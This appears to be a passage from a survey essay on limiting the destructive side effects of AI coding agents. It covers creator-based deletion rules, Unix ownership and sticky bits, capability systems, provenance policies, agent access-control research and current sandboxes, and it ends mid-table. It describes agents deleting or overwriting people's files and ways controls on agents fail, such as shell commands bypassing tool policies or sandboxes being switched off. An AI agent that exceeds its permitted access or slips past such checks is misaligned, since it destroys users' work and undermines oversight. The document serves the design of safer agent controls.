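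*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) returned to the never-acted baseline because comparing each step with doing nothing can miss delayed damage. In the paper's example, an agent opens a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise penalty gives the agent no reason to go back and close it. A coding agent could be in the same position after scheduling a script that will overwrite the user's files at midnight. It ought to cancel the script, but the stepwise baseline now includes the overwritten files, so the penalty gives it no reason to.

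Cancelling the script and deleting the report both undo the agent's own work, but only cancelling the script is desirable. According to the 2020 paper, the difference is whether the effect being undone was part of the task's objective. The same test separates the report, which was the task, from the temporary file, which was only a means to it. The creator-based rule treats the report and the temporary file alike because the agent made both. The paper suggests a task reward that counts every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would lose the reward by undoing the result. But a language-model agent that starts a new session with a different task has no such reward for last week's report, so it would need some other record of what the report was for.

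Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method avoided every side effect in worlds small enough for exact calculation. In the largest world, a learned approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents by replacing its calculated values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

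### Is the creator only a proxy?

The main objection to creator-based rules is that authorship is only a proxy for things that matter more: whether anyone values the object, whether they consent to the change and whether they could recover from it. If an agent knew all three, learning who made a file would not change its estimate of the harm. Authorship can also make an agent too permissive or too cautious. Suppose the rule is that an agent may delete whatever it created but must ask about everything else. It could then delete an irreplaceable table of prices it had made, but would have to ask before deleting a program it didn't write, even if the user could rebuild it in minutes. The owner's right to decide doesn't justify the rule either, since the creator is only a rough guide to who owns the object.

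All of this is correct, but an agent often can't observe the things that matter more than who created an object. It can't see directly how much a person values a file, and its only evidence of consent may be the words "clean this up". Asking would help, but models don't reliably ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that none of the model versions trained in the study learned to ask for clarification on new tasks when the user named an ambiguous contact.

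Recoverability is easier to check, but only partly. Git can show whether a file has uncommitted changes, but not whether the user keeps a backup on a disconnected disk. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's provider can label it "destructive". The specification treats these labels as advisory, and a deletion tool has the same label whether it is deleting a scratch file or somebody's thesis. By contrast, every tool call passes through the harness, so it has direct evidence of much of what the agent has made.

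Who made a file can be a useful proxy for whether people still want it. Suppose an agent is cleaning up a folder of 100 files, 60 made by the agent and 40 by people. People still want 2 of the agent's files and 30 of the others, but the agent doesn't know which. It could ask about all 100, or delete everything and destroy 32 files that people want. If it knows who made each file, it can delete its own 60 and ask about the other 40, losing 2 wanted files.

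Researchers who judge agents' behaviour make a similar presumption. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of harm by coding agents, lists the deletion of "unrelated pre-existing files" as typically unintended in its labelling criteria. Under these criteria, a user may want generated temporary files gone, but deleting unrelated files in `/tmp` is excessive. The criteria are based on the researchers' judgements about what users intend, not a survey of users, and they take into account an object's age and relation to the task as well as its origin.

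Who created a file becomes a less reliable sign of whether people want it as agents do more of the work that people keep. If an agent has written most of a project and people want 45 of its 60 files, an agent that deletes its own files without asking will destroy all 45. The agent would do better to record why it made each file. It could then still delete its test output freely and treat the code and reports it has delivered like anyone else's work.

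## What do file systems and cloud platforms do with creators and owners?

Operating systems keep a rough record of who made each file. When a program creates a file, the system assigns it an owner, who can do things to it that others can't. These rules long predate AI agents, but their designers worried about faulty programs as well as malicious people. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described the original aim as keeping "one user's malice or error from harming other users" and added that the reasons are just as strong if "program" replaces "user".

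### Creators as owners in the access matrix

Lampson set out permissions as a grid, the access matrix. Each row is a domain, meaning a context with its own powers, such as a user's account or a running program. Each column is an object, and each cell lists the domain's rights over that object. A running program can also have a column, because others may control it. For part of the example folder, the matrix might look like this:

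| | `billing.py` | Temporary file | The agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | owner, read, write | read | owner, control |
| Agent | read, write | owner, read, write | |
| Colleague | read | | |

In Lampson's scheme, whoever creates a file gets the "owner" right to it. An owner can add any right to the file for any domain, so the user can let the agent edit `billing.py` by adding "write" to the agent's cell. Lampson left open whether owners should also be able to remove rights. A copy flag on each right determines whether its holder can pass it on. The flag keeps an "undebugged" program from giving away access at will, and would be a sensible limit on an agent that starts subagents.

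Graham and Denning refined the access matrix in 1972. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Formalizing Access Matrices*, list the eight commands in their model. Any subject, meaning a process running in a domain, can create an object and becomes its owner, and only an owner can destroy the object.

When an agent is one of the subjects, these commands, taken literally, leave its user unable to delete the temporary files it makes. The user who starts the agent owns and controls it, so the user can remove its rights or destroy it. But the agent owns the files, and the model doesn't let one subject pass the owner right to another. If the user destroys the agent, its row disappears along with its owner rights, and then nobody can delete the files. The slides mention a possible extension that would solve this by letting a subject obtain a right that its subordinate has. The user could then delete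 the agent's files too.

### How Unix decides who can delete a file

On Unix-like systems such as Linux and macOS, every running program has an effective user ID, a number that normally identifies the account of the person who started it. When the program creates a file, this number becomes the file's owner, as the Linux man-pages' *open(2)* explains. The owner field doesn't show which program created the file. The file also gets permissions, which determine whether the owner, a group of accounts and everyone else can read, write or run it.

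Permission to delete a file depends on its directory's permissions, not the file's own. A directory is a list of names that point to files, and deleting a file removes its name from that list, so the program needs write access to the directory, according to the Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)*. Red Hat's *Sed* page makes the same distinction: a file's permissions cover the file, and a directory's permissions cover its list of files. A user can therefore delete an administrator's read-only file from the user's own directory, but can't delete a file of their own from a directory they can't write to.

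Every account needs write access to `/tmp`, which would normally let it delete everyone else's files. Unix prevents this with the sticky bit, a setting on the directory. To delete a file in a sticky directory, a program needs write access to the directory and must be running as the file's owner, the directory's owner or an administrator. NetBSD's *sticky(7)* gives `/tmp` as the typical use and says the same restriction applies to renaming. The Linux man-pages' *rename(2)* says it also applies to replacing one file by renaming another over it.

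So Unix has enforced something close to the simplest creator-based rule in sticky directories for decades. It differs mainly in identifying creators by account and in refusing the deletion instead of asking someone.

### An agent with the user's account

The rule has no effect in the example folder because the agent runs under the user's account. The user therefore owns the agent's temporary files as well as `billing.py`. The user also owns the local copy of the colleague's branch, because the user's git program wrote it to disk when fetching it.

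The chapter *Capability- and Object-Based System Concepts* in Henry Levy's 1984 book *Capability-Based Computer Systems* describes this weakness in conventional systems, where any program a user runs can reach all of that user's objects. The book is about capabilities, unforgeable references that would let a user give each program access to only the objects it needs.

The sticky bit on `/tmp` protects other people's files from the agent, but not files created by the user's other programs or by a second agent working for the same user. Agents cleaning up after themselves there can delete one another's work, because the owner field doesn't show which agent created a file.

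### A separate account for the agent

An administrator could instead give the agent its own account. Suppose the user's account is `dana` and the agent's is `agent`. Dana owns the project folder, both accounts belong to a group that can write to it, and the folder's sticky bit is on.

| What the agent tries to do | Under Dana's account | Under its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Delete its own temporary file | Succeeds | Succeeds |
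| Delete `billing.py` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Rename another file over `billing.py` | Succeeds | Fails |
| Empty `billing.py` but leave it in place | Succeeds | Succeeds if the group can write to the file |
| Delete notes Dana saved in a subfolder the agent made | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Delete Dana's home directory | Succeeds | Fails under the usual permissions |

Dana can delete anything directly inside the folder, including the agent's files, because the sticky bit doesn't restrict the folder's owner. This avoids the odd result in Graham and Denning's model.

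The last row may be the most useful, because many of the worst losses in 2026 came from commands that deleted `~` or `$HOME` by mistake. If the agent had a separate account, these names would normally refer to its own home directory, which should contain little of value. If they still pointed to Dana's home directory, the system would refuse the deletion.

Overwriting is a bigger gap, because the sticky bit doesn't stop it. Unix uses the same write permission for fixing one line of `billing.py` and for replacing the whole file, so without it the agent can't edit the file at all.

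Linux has an optional rule that comes closer. According to the Linux kernel's *namei* patch, which introduced it, the rule can block a program from opening someone else's file in a world-writable sticky directory if the program uses the option for creating files. Programs often use this option to write a file whether or not it already exists. The Linux kernel's *Restrict dangerous open in sticky directories* describes a stricter setting that also covers directories that a group can write to, like Dana's.

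But the rule exempts files that belong to the folder's owner. Dana owns the folder, so the rule wouldn't protect Dana's files. An administrator could take ownership of the folder to end the exemption, but then Dana could no longer delete the agent's files. A program can also avoid the rule by opening an existing file without the create option. The rule fits careless agents poorly because its developers designed it to stop attackers from planting files where a program expects to create its own.

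If the agent makes a subfolder called `reports`, the agent owns it and can delete everything in it, including notes that Dana adds later. If the group can't write to `reports`, Dana can't delete the agent's files there without an administrator's help. Linux also doesn't copy the sticky bit to new subfolders, so someone has to set it on each one.

Ordinary tools may also stop working. When git switches branches, it deletes the old version of each file that differs and writes a new one. If the agent runs git under its own account, the sticky bit prevents git from deleting Dana's files, and the switch fails. Dana could remove the sticky bit to let the agent work, but the agent could then delete Dana's files directly.

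### How saving a file can change its owner

A program can save changes by writing into the existing file, which keeps the file's owner, or by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one. Replacing the file is safer in a crash because the old version stays in place until the new one is complete, but the new file belongs to whoever saved it. A 2010 guide, *unix file replacement*, warns that an ordinary user who updates another user's file this way silently changes its owner.

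Agents are likely to do this because `sed -i`, a standard shell command for editing text, replaces the original file with a new one. According to the GNU documentation quoted on Red Hat Bugzilla, the command never opens the existing file for writing, so it can replace even a write-protected one. If Dana's folder had no sticky bit, the agent could use `sed -i` to correct one line of `billing.py` and become the owner of the whole file. If Dana then turned on the sticky bit, the agent could still delete the file, including everything Dana had written in it.

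With the sticky bit already on, the system blocks the replacement and Dana remains the owner. But Dana can still replace the agent's files. Suppose Dana adds two pages of notes to a report the agent wrote. If Dana's editor saves by replacing the file, Dana becomes the owner and the sticky bit stops the agent from deleting the notes. If the editor writes into the existing file, the agent remains the owner and can delete the report along with Dana's notes.

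Editors differ on whether editing a file changes its owner. GNU Emacs' *Backup Copying* explains that Emacs can back up a file by renaming it, which makes the person editing it the owner of the new file, but that by default it copies the file instead if renaming would change the owner. Vim tests whether it can give a new file the original's owner, group and permissions, and Dwivedi fixed a fault in that test in *patch 9.2.1005*. These choices are sensible for people who share files, since correcting a colleague's spelling shouldn't make the file yours. With an agent, they make any protection for Dana's notes depend on which editor Dana uses and how it is set up.

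### Platforms that give programs rights over what they made

Some newer platforms identify creators by program instead of by person. Android, Google's operating system for phones, for example, runs each app under a separate account. Since Android 10, released in 2019, "scoped storage" has limited which shared files an app can reach. Android Developers' *공유 저장소 미디어 파일에 액세스* (the Korean edition of Google's guide to shared media) explains that a camera app needs no storage permission for the photographs it takes, because it owns them. The app needs the user's permission to read other apps' photographs.

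To change another app's photographs, an Android app must ask the user for consent through a system request, according to *Files, MediaStore & Scoped Storage*, a course for Android developers. One request can cover a whole set of files. Android Developers' *Access media files from shared storage* says that an app must use the Storage Access Framework for downloads it didn't create. This framework lets the user choose files in a system window.

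Android applies the creator-based rule as a default that consent can override, and the system enforces it rather than the app. A coding agent could work the same way, with one request that lists all the other people's files it wants to delete. If someone uninstalls and reinstalls an app, Android no longer treats the app's earlier photographs as its own. Similarly, an agent whose creation record ended with each session would not recognize yesterday's temporary files as its own. Android also offers much broader access to file managers and backup apps because they can't do their job without it, and an agent asked to tidy a disk is more like a file manager than a camera app.

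Google Drive has a similar rule for outside apps. An app can request access to all of a user's files or only a per-file permission called `drive.file`. With `drive.file`, the app can reach only files that it created and files that the user opens with it or selects for it, regardless of its instructions.

An agent with this permission couldn't delete a folder of family photographs that nobody had selected. But selecting a file doesn't limit what the app can do with it. If a user selects a thesis so that an agent can correct the spelling, the agent can also delete it, provided the user could. Google also attaches the permission to the app, not to a session or agent, so two agents that run through the same app for the same user can change each other's files.

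### Kubernetes and owners of single fields

Android and Drive treat each file as a unit, so they can't show which part of a jointly written file belongs to whom. But Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, records a "manager" for each named field in a configuration, such as the number of copies of a program to run. Its documentation describes this as part of server-side apply, which lets a person or program submit only the settings relevant to them.

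Suppose the operator sets a program's memory limit to 2 gigabytes and an agent sets the number of copies to three. Each manages one field. If the agent later applies a configuration with a limit of 1 gigabyte, Kubernetes reports a conflict and names the operator as the manager. The agent can then leave the memory limit out of its configuration, accept the operator's value and become a joint manager, or force its own value and take over the field.

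The conflict message is a good model for agents because it arrives before the change and identifies whom to ask. The record can also show which parts of a configuration an agent may remove. When an agent drops the number of copies from its configuration, Kubernetes removes the setting only if nobody else manages it.

But this is a way to coordinate changes, not a security barrier. Programs choose their own manager names, and any program that can apply changes can force them through despite a conflict. A program that uses an ordinary update instead of server-side apply takes over the fields it changes without causing a conflict. The field record also doesn't protect the whole object, so an agent that gets a conflict over the memory limit can still delete the entire configuration if its account has delete permission. And the manager is whoever last set a value, who may not have created it.

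It would also be hard to do this for prose or code. The fields in a configuration file stay separate when someone edits one, but a colleague can change half a sentence that the agent wrote.

### Creator tags in the cloud

Companies that rent virtual machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS) can attach tags to them, which are labels with a name and a value. Access policies can then depend on the tags. A sample policy in AWS's documentation lets users start and stop a machine only if its `Owner` tag matches their username. A version for agents would need three rules:

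- The agent can create a machine only if it tags the machine `CreatedBy=agent-7` in the same request.
- The agent can delete a machine only if the machine has that tag.
- The agent can add tags only to machines it is creating.

Without the third rule, the agent could tag a colleague's machine as its own and then delete it. The policy also covers machines of unknown origin, because a machine without a tag doesn't match and AWS blocks the deletion.

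In the Sol incident, these rules would probably have protected the substitute machines but also blocked the authorized deletion. If the user had created the three named machines, the instruction to delete them wouldn't have changed their tags, so someone would have had to change the policy or delete the machines directly. Android's request for consent handles this case better, because the user's answer changes what the system permits.

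The tags still depend on the agent having its own identity. If it uses the user's AWS credentials, every machine it creates is tagged with the user's name, and the policy can't be used to separate the agent's machines from the user's, just as on Unix. For agents, though, the cloud is an easier place to start than a project folder, because a virtual machine is a large object with few authors, and an administrator can usually give a program its own credentials without breaking its tools.

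### Using an object's history instead of its owner

An owner field or a creator tag holds one name, from which an agent can learn little about what the object is for. Suppose Dana asks an agent to copy ten years of photographs to a new disk, and Dana then erases the old one. The agent's account created the copies, so it owns the only photographs left. The simplest creator-based rule, that an agent may delete what it created, would let the agent delete them. The owner field would be the same if the agent had made the copies for a test and nobody needed them.

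An administrator can change a file's owner, for example when an employee leaves and a colleague takes over the work. The owner field then no longer shows who wrote the file.

Park, Nguyen and Sandhu (2012), in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model (PBAC)*, proposed basing permissions on an object's history instead. Their system records the actions people perform, the data each action used, and the data it produced. Together these records form a graph, and a policy can follow the links back from an object to find out what happened to it. One example is a system for grading homework, with a policy that amounts to this:

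allow(student, replace, homework) if the student uploaded the homework and nobody has submitted it

The first condition is a creator-based rule. The second takes the right away when the student submits the work, even though the student is still its author. In Unix, someone would have to change the file's owner or permissions at that moment to get the same effect.

A similar policy for agents could separate cases that the simplest rule treats alike:

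allow(agent, delete, file) if the agent created the file, no person has edited it, and the agent has not delivered it to anyone

The agent could delete its temporary test files. It would have to ask before deleting last week's report, which it had delivered, or any file Dana had added notes to. The photographs would also count as delivered if the record included Dana's request for them.

A complete record is hard to get. Nguyen, Park and Sandhu (2013), in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties*, applied the approach to rules that keep one person from doing two conflicting jobs, such as submitting a request and approving it. They noted that most earlier work on such rules assumed the necessary information would be available. An agent's harness can log its own tool calls, but not what Dana types into an editor.

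Gaps in the log affect the three conditions differently. If the log is missing the agent's creation of a file, the first condition fails and the agent asks an unnecessary question, but if it is missing Dana's edits, the second condition appears to hold and the agent deletes them. A safer policy would require proof that the file is still as the agent left it, so that any unexplained difference counts as someone else's work.

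The third condition is harder to check because writing a report and writing test output are the same operation to a file system, and a person may start relying on a test file without telling anyone. Even if the agent recorded why it made each file, it would have to update the record when the file's purpose changed.

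## Would capabilities do better than ownership?

Unix lets a program name any file and checks only the permissions of the account the program runs under. An agent running under a user's account can therefore delete any file the user could delete if it gets a path wrong. In a capability system, a program can act only on objects it holds a reference to.

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits stated actions on it. Dennis and Van Horn introduced the word in 1966, in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, while designing a hypothetical operating system for running several programs at once. According to *Early Capability Architectures*, another chapter of Levy's book, capabilities gave them a single solution to several problems, including sharing, protection and the naming of objects.

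The more common method is an access list, which belongs to an object and records what each account may do to it. In Lampson's access matrix, an access list is one column and a program's list of capabilities is one row. The two can contain the same permissions, but with access lists a program names an object and the system looks up the program's account in that object's list, while with capabilities a program picks an entry from its own list and cannot refer to anything else.

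A model's output is text, which anyone can forge, so the harness has to keep the list. The harness might show the model that it holds items 1 to 4. The model could then send a request to delete item 3, but a request to delete item 9 would fail because the list has no such entry. Unix handles open files this way. A program refers to each open file by a small number, and the system keeps the table that links the numbers to files.

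Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that both copy a file:

- `cp foo.txt bar.txt`
- `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The first command gives `cp` two file names. `cp` needs access to all of the user's files because the user might name any of them. In the second, the shell opens the two files and passes them to `cat`. `cat` could do this job with access to nothing else, though in practice Unix gives it the user's full access too. Power that a program has merely because of the account it runs under is called ambient authority. `cp` depends on it, and so does an agent with an ordinary shell.

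### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a company had lost its billing records about eleven years earlier because of ambient authority. The company, Tymshare, sold time on its computers. It kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could tell the compiler which file to save debugging output in.

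Tymshare also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its staff had the compiler write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. For this, the compiler needed a special licence to write to files in its own directory, which also held the billing records in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

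Hardy found no good way for the compiler to check the name. It couldn't refuse every file outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse every file in SYSX either, because some users had legitimate access to it. A ban on BILL alone would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the output was correct at first and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the licence.

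The company then let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's. This worked for the billing file, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files were not the only things that needed protection. Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access lists don't solve the problem. Lecture slides with the same title, *The Confused Deputy*, explain that the check succeeds because the list for the billing file has to let the compiler write there.

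With capabilities, the compiler would have held a capability for STAT, and the user would have passed it another for the debugging file. A user without access to BILL would have had no capability for BILL to pass to the compiler.

An agent can be in the compiler's position when it holds permissions from both the user and the operator. Suppose the user isn't allowed to change `deploy.yaml`, the operator's configuration file. The agent runs under an operator account that can change the file, because the agent has to update a deployment log in the same place.

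| Hardy's story | The agent |
|---|---|
| The user names a file for debugging output | The user asks for a test summary in `deploy.yaml` |
| The compiler may write in SYSX | The agent's account may write the operator's files |
| The compiler needs this for STAT | The agent needs this for the deployment log |
| The system checks the compiler's licence | The system checks the agent's account |
| The output replaces the billing records | The summary replaces the configuration |

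An agent often chooses its own target, whereas the compiler wrote exactly where the user told it to. An agent told only to "clean this up" could delete `deploy.yaml` even though nobody named the file. Giving the agent two capabilities instead of one account doesn't fully solve this. The compiler's code for writing debugging output uses the user's capability every time, but a model chooses again at each tool call and can choose wrongly. It would be safer for the harness to write the deployment log itself, so that the agent never holds the operator's capability.

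### Four ways to get a reference

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may not trust one another, lists every way a program can come to hold a reference to an object. In the thesis, Bob is the program that gets the reference, Carol is the object, and Alice is another program.

| Route | How Bob gets a reference to Carol | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
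| Initial conditions | Bob has it from the start | The harness restores a saved session with its references |
| Parenthood | Bob creates Carol | The agent writes a temporary file |
| Endowment | Alice has a reference to Carol and includes it when she creates Bob | The agent starts a subagent and gives it one source file |
| Introduction | Alice has references to both and sends Bob the one to Carol | The user selects a file during the session |

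An agent can't get a reference by searching for a name. The agent that heard "cancel my job" and looked for the nearest match would have found only jobs it already had references to. If it had submitted the user's job itself, it would have that reference through parenthood. Otherwise, the user would have to select the job.

Parenthood, the rule that a creator receives a reference to what it creates, produces a creator-based rule without the system having to look up an owner. An agent can delete its temporary files because it received references when it made them, but it can't delete the user's files unless someone gives it references to those too. Dennis and Van Horn's design already gave a program a capability for each block of memory it created.

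A creator has less power in a capability system than the owner has in Lampson's scheme, who can give any program access to a file. Miller and Shapiro point out that Alice can give Bob access to something she created only if she has access to Bob. An agent therefore couldn't share a file with another agent it can't reach.

Taken literally, though, parenthood has the same flaw as Graham and Denning's model. When Bob creates Carol, only Bob has a reference to her, so a user couldn't delete the agent's files unless the agent shared its references. The harness can avoid this by creating files at the agent's request and keeping a second reference for the user.

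### Granting access by choosing a file

A user can introduce a program to a file simply by opening the file. Miller describes Polaris, a system that ran ordinary Windows programs such as Excel under separate accounts with almost no access. When the user double-clicked a spreadsheet, dragged it or chose it in the "open" window, Polaris gave Excel access to that one file. The user had to identify the file anyway, so granting permission took no extra step. Android's file chooser and Google Drive's per-file permission follow the same principle.

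An agent's harness could do this too. If the user drags `old_export.csv` into the conversation and types "delete this", they have both identified the file and authorized its deletion. "Clean this up" identifies only the folder, so the agent would have to propose a list of files and let the user choose from it.

A plain capability lasts forever and permits everything its object can do. To grant less, Alice can use what Miller calls Redell's caretaker, after a design from 1974. She gives Bob a reference to a small program that forwards his requests to Carol, instead of a direct reference to Carol. Alice keeps a switch, and once she turns it off, the program refuses every request. A similar program can forward only some requests, such as edits but not deletions.

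Critics of capabilities have called revocation infeasible. Miller and Shapiro reply that this is true only of the reference itself, not of the access it provides. After revocation, Bob still has his reference to the forwarder, but he can no longer use it to reach Carol. The method works only if Carol doesn't hand out direct references to herself. For agents, this means a forwarder in the file tool is of little use if the agent can also reach the file through an unrestricted shell.

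With revocation, the harness could also treat the report differently from the temporary files, even though parenthood gives the agent the same permissions over both. When the agent delivers the report, the harness could revoke the agent's permission to delete it but still let the agent delete the temporary files.

### The project folder with capabilities

Suppose the harness starts the agent with permission to read everything in the project folder and create new files there, but not to change or delete existing ones.

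| Object | What the agent can do at first | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| `billing.py` | Read | The user selects it for editing |
| `deploy.yaml` | Read | The operator grants access |
| The agent's temporary files | Read, edit, delete | The session ends, if references last only that long |
| Local copy of `fix-login` | Read | The user selects it for deletion |
| `fix-login` on the server | Nothing | Someone with access to it grants access |
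| `old_export.csv` | Read | The user selects it for deletion |

When a user tells the agent to "clean this up", it can delete its temporary files at once and offer the user a list of the rest. The agent no longer needs to know who created `old_export.csv`. It didn't make the file and nobody has given it permission to delete it, so the file is safe by default. The server's branch is also safe, because a reference to the local copy doesn't give access to the one on the server.

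The home directory is not in the table because the agent never holds a reference to it. To delete its temporary folder, the agent would use the reference it got when it made the folder, and no shell would expand `~` or `$HOME` into something else. The model could still pick the wrong item from its list, but it could only damage things on that list.

All this depends on which permissions the harness gives the agent at the start. If it lets the agent delete anything in the folder, that permission amounts to the location-based rule, and `billing.py` loses its protection.

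### Two recent systems for agents

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives each agent a list of capabilities. Each capability identifies a resource and the permitted actions, and can have an expiry date or a limit on how often the agent may use it. The agent may install tools, write its own or start subagents, but none of this gives it more access to existing resources. When the agent creates an object, the system may give the agent a reference to it, as in Miller's parenthood.

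An agent needs the relevant capability for an action, and the action must also fall within any limits set for the task, stay within budget, and either pass a fixed policy or get a person's approval. Approval can't replace a missing capability.

Agent libOS treats Git specially because one command can have many effects. It gives the model a fixed set of operations instead of letting it write arbitrary git commands, and it treats the local repository and each remote server as separate resources. An agent asked to "clean up old branches" would therefore need separate permission for the server. A person must approve each destructive operation, and the approval creates a single-use capability for that exact action. Before any change, the system checks that the repository is still in the state the agent last saw.

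Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks and ran the same scripts on simpler setups. An effect is a single change or access the test recorded.

| Setup | Tasks that passed the safety check | Unauthorized effects | Allowed effects wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools called directly | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tools with a confirmation step | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Fixed limits by type of tool | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |
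| Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Agent libOS without limits on what subagents inherit | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |

The checks worked on the cases they were built for, but the results don't measure how often a real agent would cause harm, because the scripts fixed every action in advance. Zhang deliberately made the comparison setups simple, so their scores are weak evidence about commercial products. The last row is still informative, because removing a single rule let an unauthorized effect through.

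Zhang also ran a real model 12 times on tasks that involved maintaining code, using a website, research or data analysis. All 12 runs were safe and completed the task. With so few runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound, if the runs are independent).

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, take a less strict approach. Their system keeps a table of permissions, each of which pairs a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When an agent makes a call, code supplied by the application works out which permissions are sufficient. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains:

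needed permissions − granted permissions = nothing

When an agent uses a browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see or use. The design draws on Unix permissions more than on capabilities, since the agent can name any resource and the system then checks the name. But the agent starts with no permissions over protected resources, and the design doesn't rely on the user's account.

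In one of the paper's two case studies, an agent booked a flight using Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read June's calendar did not let it read July's or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but it needed the user's permission to book a specific flight and separate permission to read the credit card. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests on purpose and reported no success rates, so the case study demonstrates the restrictions without measuring how well they work.

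AC4A also shows what a system loses without parenthood. In its calendar example, permission to create an event doesn't include permission to change it. An agent that misspells a title needs "write" permission for that day to correct it, which also lets it delete everyone else's events that day. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge a similar risk, that an agent with permission to modify one event could later delete another. If the agent could always edit the events it had created, the user wouldn't have to grant the broader permission.

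### Where the field stands

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) sorts recent work into writing policies, passing authority between agents, checking actions and controlling where information goes. Capabilities appear in several of these areas. CAPMAS, for example, gives subagents tokens that they can pass on with fewer permissions but not more. Other systems leave passwords and keys with an intermediary that makes requests for the agent, so the agent has no credentials to leak.

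The survey also covers ZTAC, which finds the actual object behind a name before deciding whether to allow an action, and checks again when the action runs. These checks could catch the home directory and Windows junction errors without replacing file names altogether.

Zhou and Zhang mainly worry that restrictions get lost between components that each work correctly. In their example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, and the written policy records that permission. But the system issues a credential that only permits sending mail, without naming a recipient, so the mail server would accept a message to Bob. The same could happen with "delete the temporary files you made" if the credential permits deleting any file in the folder.

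They also call for benchmarks that measure which unauthorized effects remain possible as well as which ones occur, because an agent can behave well in a test while holding excessive permissions that it happened not to use. By that standard, an agent with full access to the user's account scores badly even if it has never deleted the wrong file.

### What capabilities leave open

Most agents get much of their usefulness from the shell, where programs such as git, compilers and test suites rely on ambient authority to open files by name. Zhang acknowledges that if an agent has separate permission to run another program, that program can still call git with the host user's full authority, bypassing all the restrictions on git.

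Miller proposes restricting old programs from outside, as Polaris did with Excel, and replacing them gradually. For an agent, that means running the shell where it can reach only the files the agent has references to. But everything run in the shell would still share that access, so a faulty test script could delete any file that the shell can delete. Hardy, whose company built a capability-based operating system, was more sceptical, writing that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Miller's approach is more realistic for coding agents, since nobody is going to rewrite every developer's tools first, but most of the protection would depend on whatever confines the shell.

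People may also grant too much. Selecting the whole project folder is quicker than selecting twelve files, and an agent often can't tell at the start which files it will need. AC4A has a YOLO mode in which a language model grants whatever permissions the agent lacks. Its designers say this provides no security beyond a log.

Defenders of capabilities reply that people grant less when doing so takes no extra effort. Miller reports that Polaris users regularly ran spreadsheets with macros enabled, because a malicious macro could no longer reach their other files. This is encouraging, but choosing a spreadsheet to open is much more specific than asking an agent to fix a bug. For less specific tasks, Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent first gets limited access to inspect the project, then proposes a plan and asks for any further permissions it needs. This suits bug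 fixing well, since an agent can read the code before editing it.

Capabilities help least when several people's work is in one file. Like write permission in Unix, a capability to edit `billing.py` lets an agent replace the whole file as well as fix one line. Parenthood doesn't help, because adding a function to an existing file doesn't create a new object. Defenders can reply that a forwarder can enforce any restriction a programmer can write down. For example, it could save the old version before every edit, or refuse changes outside the function the user asked the agent to fix. But to protect a colleague's lines specifically, the forwarder would need a record of which lines the colleague wrote, and neither the capability nor the file contains one.

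## What do current agent sandboxes protect?

Most coding agents on sale today run under the user's account rather than using capabilities, and the harness adds further limits. Zhong and colleagues sort these limits into policies on built-in tools, filters on shell commands and operating-system sandboxes. Nearly all of them depend on where an object is, so an agent that is allowed to delete its own temporary files is usually also allowed to delete the user's uncommitted work in the same directory. Claude Code's auto mode is the main exception.

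### Three kinds of guardrail

A policy on a built-in tool allows a call, blocks it or requires the user's approval, depending on the path in the call. An instruction in the prompt is weaker because, as Anthropic explains, it affects what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. But a tool policy doesn't cover the shell, a gap that Zhong and colleagues found in 77 of their 290 reports.

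A filter compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns. A match can allow the command, block it or send it to the user for approval. But different commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can vary between machines. This weakness contributed to 52 reports. A filter also can't apply a creator-based rule by itself, because a file's name doesn't show who created it.

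The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits, so they apply to every program a command starts. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, shell commands in Claude Code's sandbox can by default read most of the computer but write only inside the working directory. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow Claude Code's permission rules instead.

Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that were poorly suited to the work. Some blocked legitimate commands, such as test suites and builds. When this happens, the harness offers to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers some users turn the sandbox off. Even a sandbox that works as intended lets the agent delete any writable file inside it.

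### Five products compared

The table gives the default settings. For Claude Code and Codex, the file and sandbox settings come from the companies' documentation. The rest comes from Zhong and colleagues' comparison, and the products may have changed since.

| Product | Writing files inside the project | Writing files outside it | Built-in filter rules | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
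| Claude Code, auto mode | Allowed | A second model decides | About 150 | Off until the user turns it on |
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Off until the user turns it on |
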